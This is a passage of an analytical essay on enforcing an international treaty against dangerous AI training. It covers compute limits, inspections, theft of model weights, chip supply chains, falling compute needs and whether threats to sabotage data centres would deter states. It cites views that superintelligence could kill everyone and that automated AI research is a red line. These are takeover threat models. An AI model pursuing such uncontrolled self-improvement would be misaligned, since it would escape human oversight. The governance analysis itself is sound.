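The MIRI draft therefore counts operations, which inspectors can check. But Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, so they set the limit low enough that some models available in 2025 had already passed it. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the permitted number of operations. A training run above the limit would clearly break the rule, but it would be weak evidence of an approaching catastrophe, and governments would find it hard to justify killing people on that evidence alone.

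Inspections could settle many of these doubts, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states threaten sabotage to obtain them. AI systems might eventually carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, which would protect the owner's secrets. MIRI objects that using threats to obtain inspections is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish violations that it needs inspectors to detect. It would have to threaten something else, such as the rival's ordinary industry. Threats of force did get inspectors into Iraq and chemicals out of Syria, but both countries were far weaker than the United States, and China would be much harder to coerce.

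### Copies, chips and repairs

Bombs can destroy chips, but a model survives if its owner keeps a copy of the weights elsewhere. Iran could move its uranium before an attack but could not copy it. MIRI notes that an AI developer whose training run is sabotaged can resume from the last good copy. Amazon's customers recovered similarly, by restoring their data in other regions.

A ban is also harder to enforce if model weights can be stolen. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their article, counts such theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft might preserve the balance of power, but it would undermine a ban by spreading the dangerous model. Because a finished model can be stolen, an attack meant to enforce a ban has to come before training finishes,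 when the evidence that the model will be dangerous is weakest.

Hardware gives attackers a better opportunity. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. If these companies refused to sell to a country that had lost its chips in an attack, that country might need many years to replace them. Syria was in a similar position after the raid on al-Kibar. But refusing sales would not work against the United States, which controls part of the supply chain, and would work less well against China, which has its own chip makers.

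The draft treaty leaves existing chips in use so that people can keep the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues recognise that this shortens the breakout time, because a state that abandoned the treaty could start training at once. If the world instead dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Other governments would then have much more time to respond without bombing, but the world would have to give up nearly all current AI.

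### Less computing for the same model

Each year, improved methods cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to about a third, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations now would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years. Its developer could then train it without approval or monitoring, unless the coalition lowered its limits. Nuclear inspectors do not face this problem, because the enrichment work needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

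The limit on clusters would weaken in the same way. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After a year of typical progress, they could train an equally capable model in 16 months, and after two years in about five months. The targets for bombing would then be offices with a few computers, and there could be thousands of such offices.

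Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut computing needs about sevenfold, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. Scher and colleagues therefore think research must be restricted as well as chips. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. They propose interviews, embedded auditors and protection for whistleblowers. Article XII lists hardware and facilities as targets, but not people. If the restrictions on research failed, attacks on data centres would become less and less useful.

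### Civilian users and nuclear-armed owners

Few people would have noticed in their daily lives if Natanz had stopped working, but the attacks on Amazon interrupted banking across a country. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary services and to put large data centres in remote places. Remote sites would put fewer bystanders at risk, but an attack could still interrupt services that people elsewhere depend on.

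Armed forces may also depend on data centres in other countries. Israel's army reportedly kept intercepted phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands until Microsoft cut off access in 2025. An attack on a data centre in one country could therefore damage another country's military and draw that country into the conflict.

Apart from the missiles fired towards Dimona, all the attacks on nuclear programmes hit countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on a leading AI project would probably have to hit the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. Even a cyberattack would be dangerous. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

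Yudkowsky accepts the risk of war because he expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. If he is right, even a very dangerous attack could be worth making. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. That is still an enormous risk, but a government that believed the figure would have to weigh it against the chance that an attack starts a nuclear war and the chance that it achieves only a delay. American officials faced a similar question about China in 1964 and decided that they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

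The draft treaty would reduce the danger by putting the United States and China on the same side. They would then mostly enforce it against countries with fewer chips and, in most cases, no nuclear weapons. Such a country would be more like Syria in 2007, but it would also be less likely to build superintelligence first.

### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Wildeford and Delaney argue that mutual sabotage lacks the features that make nuclear deterrence stable. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and its victim can usually see it coming, tell who launched it and retaliate devastatingly. Both sides know this, and the weapons do not launch themselves. With AI, rivals may disagree about which project is intolerable, fail to see it or doubt that sabotage would stop it. People also regard training a model as normal business and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage, so rivals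 might not believe a government that threatened such a strike.

MIRI likewise expects sabotage to slow an AI project without stopping it. Its evidence includes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. The sample of games is small, but the outcome resembles what happened at Natanz after Stuxnet. If a government believes that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance, the prospect of a delay may not deter it. Its rival would then have to threaten wider punishment, which would raise the risk of war.

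But a short delay could matter more in AI than it did in Iran. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States, so a delay of a few months could erase most of the US lead. That gives both countries a reason to sabotage each other without giving them a reason to stop developing AI.

In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks answered the complaint about unclear limits by proposing "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research" as a red line. He expects this research to take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. MIRI replies that this is about as late as anyone could react, and that the research might go faster than he expects. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

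The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney agrees that nuclear deterrence is more stable, but thinks they overstate the difficulties. The largest AI projects need enormous concentrations of chips, which other states can watch and cripple. States that valued this arrangement could agree to keep their computing centralised and unfortified, and could negotiate red lines. This answer is reasonable as long as the most dangerous projects need huge data centres. It also depends on rivals choosing to stay vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did to some extent when they limited missile defences in 1972.

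MIRI would draw the line much earlier, as the draft treaty does, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other governments could observe a breach more easily, but everyone would give up some of the benefits of better AI. Under the treaty, force would still only delay a determined state, but members would already have counted most of the chips, and the two strongest powers would be working together.

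The United States could also reject mutual vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which it threatens massive retaliation for any sabotage, hardens its data centres and conceals its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than a standoff without agreed red lines. If the strategy worked, China would have to decide whether to attack while knowing less about American projects.
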